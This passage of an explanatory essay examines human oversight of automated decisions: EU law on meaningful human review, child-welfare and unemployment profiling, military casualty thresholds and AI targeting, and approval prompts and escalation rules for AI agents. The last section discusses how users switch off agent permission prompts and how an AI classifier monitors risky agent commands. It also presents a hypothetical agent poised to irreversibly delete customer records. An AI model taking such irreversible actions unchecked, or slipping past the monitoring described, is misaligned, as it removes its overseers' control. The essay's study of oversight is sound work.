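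The second check is useful only if it is independent of the first. Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If a second reviewer is equally good and judges independently, both will confirm only 4%. If the second sees the first one's approval and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at resisting an automated aid, though those crews worked together. Reviewers who work separately will still make some of the same mistakes, because a false match that one person confirms is often a close resemblance that another would confirm too.

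Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so there are no records of how well it works. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as deciding who receives public benefits, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

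### When the human role is only nominal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. Because the right is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency may be tempted to have an employee click "confirm" and then claim that a human made the decision.

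In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case.

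The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", and it concerned two separate organisations. Still, its reasoning suggests that an agency can't rely on a caseworker's signature if the software effectively determines what she signs. A high confirmation rate alone wouldn't prove that the software does so, since most of the decisions may be sound. What she did before confirming them also matters.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on this question in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, such as the Belfast mother's payroll record. A reviewer who looked only at the airline data would be repeating the software's work. The authority's earlier *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*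 (2025) drew on Article 14 of the AI Act, so regulators may come to interpret the two laws in similar ways.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposes a stricter test, although it stresses that this is not a legal interpretation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and oversee it accordingly. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Under the EDPS's presumption, an agency would have to treat its reviewers as part of an automated process unless it could show that they did more than follow the system's recommendations.

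### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used something close to an ethical checkpoint since August 2016. When someone phones its child-welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Software gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. It predicts whether each child will end up in care and whether there will be another call, and displays the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for placement in care, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send it for investigation.

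The threshold concerns a grave outcome and, unlike Canada's, applies to individual cases. But the county's extra step makes it harder to reject a harmful recommendation, whereas the one at the Belfast benefits agency makes it harder to carry one out. The county's step protects children whom a worker might overlook, but not families that the software wrongly labels as dangerous.

A software fault let researchers see how workers responded to wrong scores. Some database queries had returned zeros in place of real information, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including the period before the county introduced the tool. The researchers excluded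 calls that the county must investigate by law.

The tool clearly influenced which cases the workers chose to investigate. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has capacity for. But for calls whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

Even so, workers often disagreed with the label. They and their supervisors referred only 66% of the calls labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and 57% when the label was wrong.

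Workers did especially well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label had roughly the same chance of investigation regardless of the displayed score, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The British breast-screening readers and the Australian medical students did much worse when their software failed to warn them.

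The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear effect only among the highest displayed scores. Workers rejected wrong mandatory labels more often than right ones, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labeled cases. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a call can be worrying without scoring 18. Because nobody recorded what the workers would have done without the label, the study can't show how much automation bias there was.

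It also measures "wrong" against the score the software should have displayed, not against what was happening to the child. The investigations provide a partial check. Among the cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers seem to have recognised families who needed help. There is no equivalent check on the calls they rejected.

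Another weakness is that the recalculation used later records, in which some details had changed, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. A change that resulted from an investigation could have made the recalculated score agree with the worker's decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had much less effect than the faulty queries.

The study can't show whether asking a supervisor improved the decisions, because the same rule applied to every labelled call and the analysis does not separate the supervisor's judgement from the worker's. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead credit the fact that workers had heard the call, could look up the correct family history themselves, and had time to do it. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Someone hired a year later might never have learned to read the records without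 a score beside them.

### Clerks who hardly ever disagreed

In 2014 Poland's government gave job centres software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using their registration data and their answers in a standard interview. The profile determined what help each person could get, and people in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. The clerks who conducted the interviews could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

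Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied Poland's profiling system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Explanations for the low figure included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the government had used a regulation rather than a statute to decide what data to collect. The government abolished the profiling the following year.

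| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The call and the family's full records | A standard interview and registration data |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | Too little to reconsider the profile |
| Authority | Workers chose, but needed approval to reject a mandatory label | Clerks could change the profile |
| Cost of disagreeing | Asking a supervisor | Fear of trouble with a supervisor |

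The Polish clerks had the power to disagree, but they used it far less than workers who needed permission. One possible reason is that a supervisor who approves a decision shares responsibility for it, while a clerk who changed a profile on her own would have borne the blame alone if she was wrong. The EDPS likewise notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear it will later prove right. If fear of blame is the reason, making it easy to consult a colleague could improve a checkpoint more than making the override button bigger.

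Experience may have mattered too. Allegheny's workers had spent years choosing which calls to investigate, but nobody had sorted Poland's unemployed into these three profiles before. A clerk might have known that a man needed training without having an independent idea of which profile he belonged in.

The figures don't measure automation bias in Poland, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. A clerk could have influenced the result earlier by recording a borderline answer in the man's favour, which would not count as a change. The two agencies differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which condition mattered most.

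Some reviewers have no authority. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, as the EDPS points out, so more time and better information would have made little difference.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

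Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests they can't. If he is right, a human reviewer leaves a flawed algorithm's problems in place while making it look safe enough to use. The agency and the company that sold the software can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

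This objection is a particular problem for ethical checkpoints because their name is reassuring. If a journalist asked why the benefits agency relies on airline records that omit land crossings, a minister could answer that every serious case goes through an ethical checkpoint, which would shift the argument from the missing border data to the caseworker.

Green wants institutions to do most of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. HMRC would have struggled to meet these requirements when it dropped the payroll check.

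The Allegheny study shows that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. But it does little to weaken Green's proposal, because it is the sort of evidence he wants agencies to provide. It also covers only one office, whose staff had unusually good information, and a law that merely requires "a human" would treat that office and a Polish job centre alike.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. On this view, the Polish clerks failed because of conditions that the government could have changed. The AI Act requires competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case, which would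 probably be the most expensive requirement to meet.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share much of Green's scepticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers add a person to a system and expect that person's strengths to make up for the machine's weaknesses. The combination can instead be slow, biased and inflexible. But they also point out that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as explaining a decision, treating people with dignity or slowing the process down. If the Belfast mother wants somebody to listen and give reasons, a caseworker may do that well even while missing some of the software's mistakes.

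This is a good reason for a law to specify the reviewer's purpose. It doesn't fully answer Green, because the mother would presumably rather keep her payments than lose them after a respectful conversation.

Without the requirement for human review, some agencies might abandon a bad algorithm, while others would run it with no reviewer. Green's argument is strongest in the first case, where the promise of review persuades an agency to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. In the second, even a reviewer who catches one error in five is better than none, provided that other staff don't become less careful because she is there. The 41 policies cannot show which case is more common, but Green's approval process would at least force an agency to discuss the question before the software goes live.

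### Eighty-two answers in twenty minutes

The laws contain little about what it is like to review a machine's decisions all day. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explored this in workshops with four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists. Each group met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session, participants checked an AI system's marks on student tests, then discussed how they had approached the task. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

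Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier when they worked out where the AI was weak and looked for points it had wrongly awarded, concentrated on borderline cases, or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

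The last approach shows why job satisfaction is an unreliable guide to good oversight, since the files reviewers most enjoy are unlikely to be the ones where a mistake does the most harm. A checkpoint could choose for them by sending them the cases with the most at stake. But the findings cover how reviewers experienced the work, not how many wrong marks they caught, so they can't show that the approaches that made reviewers happier were also more accurate.

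Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues based twelve interface recommendations on these wishes.

A second team led by Faas then followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through three months of real oversight work (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*). An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its anonymised conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave them four questionnaires.

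The tutors found the workload tolerable and felt free to do the task in their own way, but they disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before it was used, and the team updated the assistant with it only once.

For the final weeks, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors pick which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. A feature for sharing conversations with colleagues gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if reviewers never see what their interventions change.

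Eight tutors at one university are a small sample, and five conversations a week is a light load compared with a queue of sixty benefit files. The tutors also read the conversations after the students had finished, so this was an audit rather than a checkpoint. A caseworker who overrides a stop order, by contrast, can see that the payment goes ahead.

The Belfast reviewer usually doesn't find out whether she was right. The hiring and banking professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre had the same complaint about their ordinary work. An agency could tell her three months later that the mother's payslips had confirmed her override, or that another family whose payments she stopped had won an appeal. She would then know whether to trust her own judgement more, and in which kinds of case. The agency would also have to follow up a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, because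 families who have lost their income may not have the time or confidence to complain.

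## Casualty thresholds and target approval in war

Public agencies rarely set a numerical threshold of harm above which a decision must go to someone more senior. The American military did so for years with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). If planners expected a strike to cause more civilian casualties than the NCV, the commander needed approval from a higher authority, sometimes the president.

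The NCV is the clearest numerical moral threshold anyone has used, and it also has the other parts of an ethical checkpoint. A high enough casualty estimate puts the strike on hold until a higher authority reviews it. However, officers rather than automated systems usually recommended the strikes, so the history of the NCV is better evidence about thresholds and escalation than about automation bias.

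### From target to approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method in detail, although a classified version has since replaced it. Planners had to answer five questions before an attack:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
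4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is that excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

To answer the second and third questions, analysts worked through up to four levels. At the first, they drew a zone around the target large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the zone contained nothing civilian, the estimate was "low" and the analysis usually ended there. Otherwise, they shrank the zone by limiting the attack to guided weapons, then to a particular warhead, and then to one that would explode underground or inside the target. At the first three levels, "low" meant that an unprotected person standing at the edge of the zone could still be seriously wounded, but the chance was below 10%.

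If civilian buildings were still inside the zone, analysts moved to a fifth level and estimated the casualties in each one:

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is 1 for the inner half of the zone and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches.

In an invented example, half of a three-storey block of flats, 50 feet by 40, lies in the outer part of the zone, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. If flats in this region hold four people per 1,000 square feet by day and ten at night, that area holds 12 people by day and 30 at night. The casualty estimate is a quarter of those figures, or 3 by day and 7.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to 8. The commander can approve a daytime attack himself if the NCV is five, but if it is two, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the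 president, unless they have delegated it. If the block reached into the inner half of the zone, the estimates would rise to 12 and 30.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The densities are typical figures for a type of building, and the method does not account for passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapon malfunctions, or secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

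A casualty threshold cannot stop a strike when the estimate misses the civilians at risk, as happened in Mosul in March 2017. American forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and accounts conflict on whether earlier information pointed to a high risk. The general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

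According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. The formula includes people around the target, but it includes people inside only if analysts know the building also has a civilian use. If a school is listed as a barracks by mistake, the estimate leaves out the children inside. The analyst had to confirm that somebody had identified the target, but was not responsible for identifying it.

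### Thirty, zero and no number

According to Peter Gersten, who headed the cell running Predator drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the casualty threshold originated in an argument about one strike. On 7 October 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida refused permission to fire because the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar escaped, and a few months later US Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on how many civilian casualties a commander could accept.

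The number then varied a great deal. Gersten, who later became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the number depended partly on the target's importance. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. It also reports that from late 2015 the Pentagon let the general in charge of the campaign approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's permission.

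| Operation or period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Hunt for Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| Most targets during much of the Obama administration | 0 |
| Some strikes on Islamic State, 2015–16 | About 15, on request |
| US doctrine from 2018 | No fixed value |

Civilians sometimes died even when the limit was zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that breached a threshold written as "NCV = 0". The American government later admitted to 14 more incidents with civilian casualties.

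The Pentagon removed the casualty threshold from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it was neither effective nor useful. The classified instruction that replaced the 2015 one leaves the threshold out of the method. Rules for particular operations are often secret, so some may still contain one.

### A limit that becomes an allowance

Critics object that commanders may treat the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), which is meant to make them think, as a number of civilians they are free to kill. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so four deaths might be excessive for a minor target even if the NCV is five. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) treats the NCV as one example of a wider habit of turning legal and moral judgements into numbers, which she expects AI to strengthen.

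Gersten's account suggests that the NCV was meant from the start partly to give permission. He says an agreed number would let a general say "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in" and tell the lawyers to stand down. The value therefore served to clear strikes below it as well as to hold those above it, much as a green tick would clear every benefits decision that passes the trigger.

Requiring higher approval above the casualty threshold may not have achieved much either. When Gersten needed authority for 15 casualties, he phoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes waking him. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Gersten may have asked only when he had a good case, so the perfect record doesn't prove that Austin approved requests automatically. But Austin was relying on the judgement of the officer who wanted to strike.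 Gersten says the discussion could take hours when there was more time, which sounds much more like a reassessment.

Military officers reply that the value never replaced the law. A strike below the limit still had to be proportionate, and the commander had to weigh the estimate against everything else he knew. The 2015 instruction states that the method "should not be used as the sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. David Deptula, a retired general who helped design the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argues that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and backfires, because a longer war gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. *Avoiding collateral damage on the battlefield*, written by former service members for Just Security, also emphasises the procedures that protect civilians, but accepts that claims of insufficient progress deserve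 serious attention.

This reply is correct about the law, but the criticism concerns how commanders behave when they have a casualty threshold, and there is little evidence on that. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, says that lower thresholds strongly tend to mean less civilian harm. But the rules loosened in late 2016 while the fighting was moving through the dense streets of Mosul, so the threshold alone can't explain the rise in deaths there. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch says that having a threshold also forces officials to discuss how much harm is acceptable before a campaign begins.

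Both sides would benefit from knowing how accurate the estimates are. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, says planners used old census figures and the military does not check predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon says it updates the method regularly, but that statistics on how well a particular tool protects civilians are generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagrees and points out that predicted and actual harm differ. Until the comparison is published, outsiders cannot tell whether strikes estimated to cause three casualties tend to cause about three or far more.

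### Two aircraft in 2003

The Patriot air defence system is a clearer case of people acting on a machine's output. Its software classifies objects on radar, and in 2003 its crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

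The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none. They had about a minute to decide and believed the missile was heading toward them. In the American case, the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software.

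People often cite these deaths as examples of automation bias, and both crews acted on a wrong classification, as their training encouraged. But in the Tornado case it is hard to identify contradicting evidence that the Patriot crew ignored. They saw only a symbol on a screen, while the Australian trainees could see the man raising a camera. The one check available to the Patriot crew supported the machine's classification, and their battery lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.

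The inquiry concluded that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay might therefore have saved two lives, even if the operators had trusted the software completely. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have got the operators killed, so a fixed delay is a poor safeguard when they are firing in self-defence.

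### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The sources also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

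The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that commanders assess the proportionality of each strike.

*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attacks but said it had continued to follow the law. The report supports the sources' claim about permitted casualties much more than their claim about 20 seconds per name, which still depends on unnamed sources. At that rate, one officer could have cleared all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A 10% error rate would have put some 3,700 people on the list by mistake.

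Jovchevski and colleagues classify 20-second target approvals as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, because officers can't examine the contradicting evidence in that time. Even a sceptical officer can't go through phone records or surveillance footage in 20 seconds, so her approval reveals little about how much she trusts the software. The people at fault are mainly those who organised a review that could not work.

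The remedy depends on which problem is present. Cognitive forcing might improve the judgement of an officer who has an hour to review a target but doesn't use it, while an officer who has 20 seconds needs more time or fewer targets. The two problems can be hard to separate. Abraham's sources said that the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices. If some of them had time to examine it but didn't because they believed the machine was usually right, their approvals would still show automation bias.

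### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Early figures came from Iranian officials, and Stewart and Ali could not independently confirm them (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*).

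The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By late September, the Pentagon had not released the results. That month, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, but the detailed allegations about AI are about the Minab strike.

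Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They told reporters that the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault left little time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school stood on land once part of a military compound, and the intelligence was out of date. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed changes to the site going back nearly a decade, and the site was operating openly as a school. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians, and no one from those teams had reviewed the site.

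The allegation about AI concerns the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The officials said that some staff relied on it too heavily because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies.

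If the officials are right, this was an omission error on a terrible scale. The contradicting evidence seems to have been available, but the staff may not have had time to look for it. If they didn't, Jovchevski and colleagues would also call much of this wrongful use.

It is not possible to tell from the published accounts how much the software contributed. The Hindustan Times and Zee News both repeat a Bloomberg report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The officials may prefer to blame the White House's timetable or a contractor's software, while Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the data. Even a complete and honest report would list several causes that occurred together. With another week, the staff might have noticed the school, or they might have kept trusting Maven.

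These cases also lack a comparison group. Investigators examine the strikes that go badly wrong, and nobody has published how often Maven's users accepted a bad target, how often the software helped them reject one, or how often planners accepted bad targets without it. The same is true of Lavender and the Patriots. Such cases can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happened, but not that AI made it more likely.

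A casualty threshold might not have helped in Minab even if the Pentagon had kept one. If planners believed the building was military, the formula in the 2015 instruction would have left out everyone inside it. The instruction also required analysts who had no imagery less than 90 days old to present the additional risk to the commander, but that requirement did not block the strike.

### Control before the decision

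One response to these cases is to put human control mainly in the design of a system and hardly at all in the moment of decision. By the time an officer sees a target, other people have chosen the data, the classification rules and the number of targets she must clear. If they chose badly, she often can't tell. The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. Narrower criteria might have protected the Tornado without a frightened crew having to do anything more. A rule that removed every target without recent imagery would likewise not have depended on someone in Central Command being suspicious.

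Dorsey has much the same worry about armies that Green has about public agencies. People tend to treat errors in decision-support software as unimportant because they assume a human will correct them later, so a commander might tolerate an outdated database.

But design also has limits. Lists of protected sites and Arkin's ethical governor both depend on correct facts, and a school is safe only if someone has recorded it as a school. In Mosul, the fact that mattered was who was in the building that day, which no designer could have known. Dorsey herself wants commanders to keep judging each case, because proportionality depends on circumstances that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

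The final check is worth keeping, but its quality depends on decisions commanders make well before it, including how many targets to attack at once. An independent ten-minute check of each of the first 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A reviewer can look at a recent photograph in ten minutes, but may need longer to establish what a building is used for.

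## Approval prompts and escalation in AI agents

People who use AI agents also routinely lack time for each decision. An agent carries out tasks with software tools, such as a database or a command line, and may ask for permission dozens of times a day. The person who answers is usually the one who set the task and wants it finished.

Agents stop for a person in two ways. With approval prompts, a fixed rule lists the actions that need permission, and the software asks the user before each one, however confident the model is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical example, in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. With escalation, the language model that runs the agent decides when a case needs a person and refers it to one, as the supermarket agent usually did with its $45,000 order.

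### "Delete the customers who have left"

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a standard rule for escalation. An agent should ask a person if any one of three conditions is met: its chance of success is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a limit.

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent to "delete the customers who have left". The agent finds 1,200 people who haven't ordered anything for two years and prepares to remove them from the database. The shop requires at least a 90% chance of success and a cost of no more than $500 for the agent to act without asking. "Left" might mean only the 80 people who closed their accounts, so the agent puts its chance of having understood correctly at 70%, which is too low. The shop keeps no backup, so the deletion would be irreversible. Rebuilding the records would cost about $5 each in staff time, or $6,000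 in total, far above the limit. For all three reasons, the agent should ask the manager before deleting anything.

Ordinary code can check whether a backup exists and multiply 1,200 by $5, but the 70% confidence estimate has to come from the model. If the model had treated "left" as "inactive" and estimated 95%, the confidence condition would not have stopped it. The backup and dollar-amount conditions still would have, which is a good reason not to rely on the model's confidence alone.

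None of the three conditions depends on who might get hurt. One of the 1,200 customers may be waiting for a refund, and her record may be the only proof that the shop owes her money. The prompt goes to the manager, who loses nothing if she never gets her refund. To make the prompt an ethical checkpoint, the shop would need a moral threshold, such as any deletion that affects a customer with an unpaid refund. The prompt should also show the manager that 14 of the 1,200 customers have unpaid refunds, because he is unlikely to work that out from a database command.

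### How sure is sure enough

The shop's limit of 90% was arbitrary. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the limit from costs. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *c_w* the cost of a wrong action and *c_ℓ* the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*)·*c_w* on average, and asking costs *c_ℓ*, so the agent should ask whenever

*p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w*

If the manager's attention costs $5 and a mistaken deletion costs $6,000, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure the deletion is correct. If a mistake costs only four times as much as asking, the agent can act without asking when it is at least 75% sure.

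This formula assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for an agent that can pass its task to a more capable one. When no work remains except to deliver the result, the limit becomes

*q − γ / L*

where *q* is the chance that the senior agent gets it right, *γ* is the cost of asking and *L* is the loss from a mistake. If asking costs a quarter of the loss, a perfect senior agent gives the same limit of 75%, while one that is right 80% of the time lowers it to 55%. (When the junior agent still has a lot of work to do, the limit rises, because finishing the job also costs money.)

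Automation bias makes approval prompts less useful than this formula suggests. The senior agent does the task itself, whereas a manager often just reads a proposal and clicks to approve it. A manager who approves whatever the agent proposes is right exactly as often as the agent, so asking him takes time without preventing any mistakes.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

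As with the benefits reviewer's confirmations, a high approval rate may reflect good requests or inattentive users. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading. It notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The comparison shows that users are willing to refuse, but not that they catch more mistakes in plans. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, but she is less likely to have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

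Users' settings are better evidence of impatience. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of them had made it broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Programmers who are tired of a checkpoint can remove it in a few seconds, whereas hospital doctors can usually only dismiss an alert.

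Experience also changes how people supervise an agent. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. But the more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

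If that is right, the experienced users are still supervising. Still, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own account, notes that manual approval was the default. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but taken a while to change the setting. Others who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

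Interrupting the agent is a reasonable way to supervise a long programming task, where the user can undo a bad edit. It wouldn't save the shop's customer records, because the deletion could finish before the manager had read the command.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

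Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a separate AI classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's published counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

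For these commands, requiring human approval on top of the software check would have added almost nothing, stopping 943 commands instead of 937.

This is a direct test of commission errors, with the evidence visible on the person's screen. The low catch rate is probably partly due to the setting, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving. However, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

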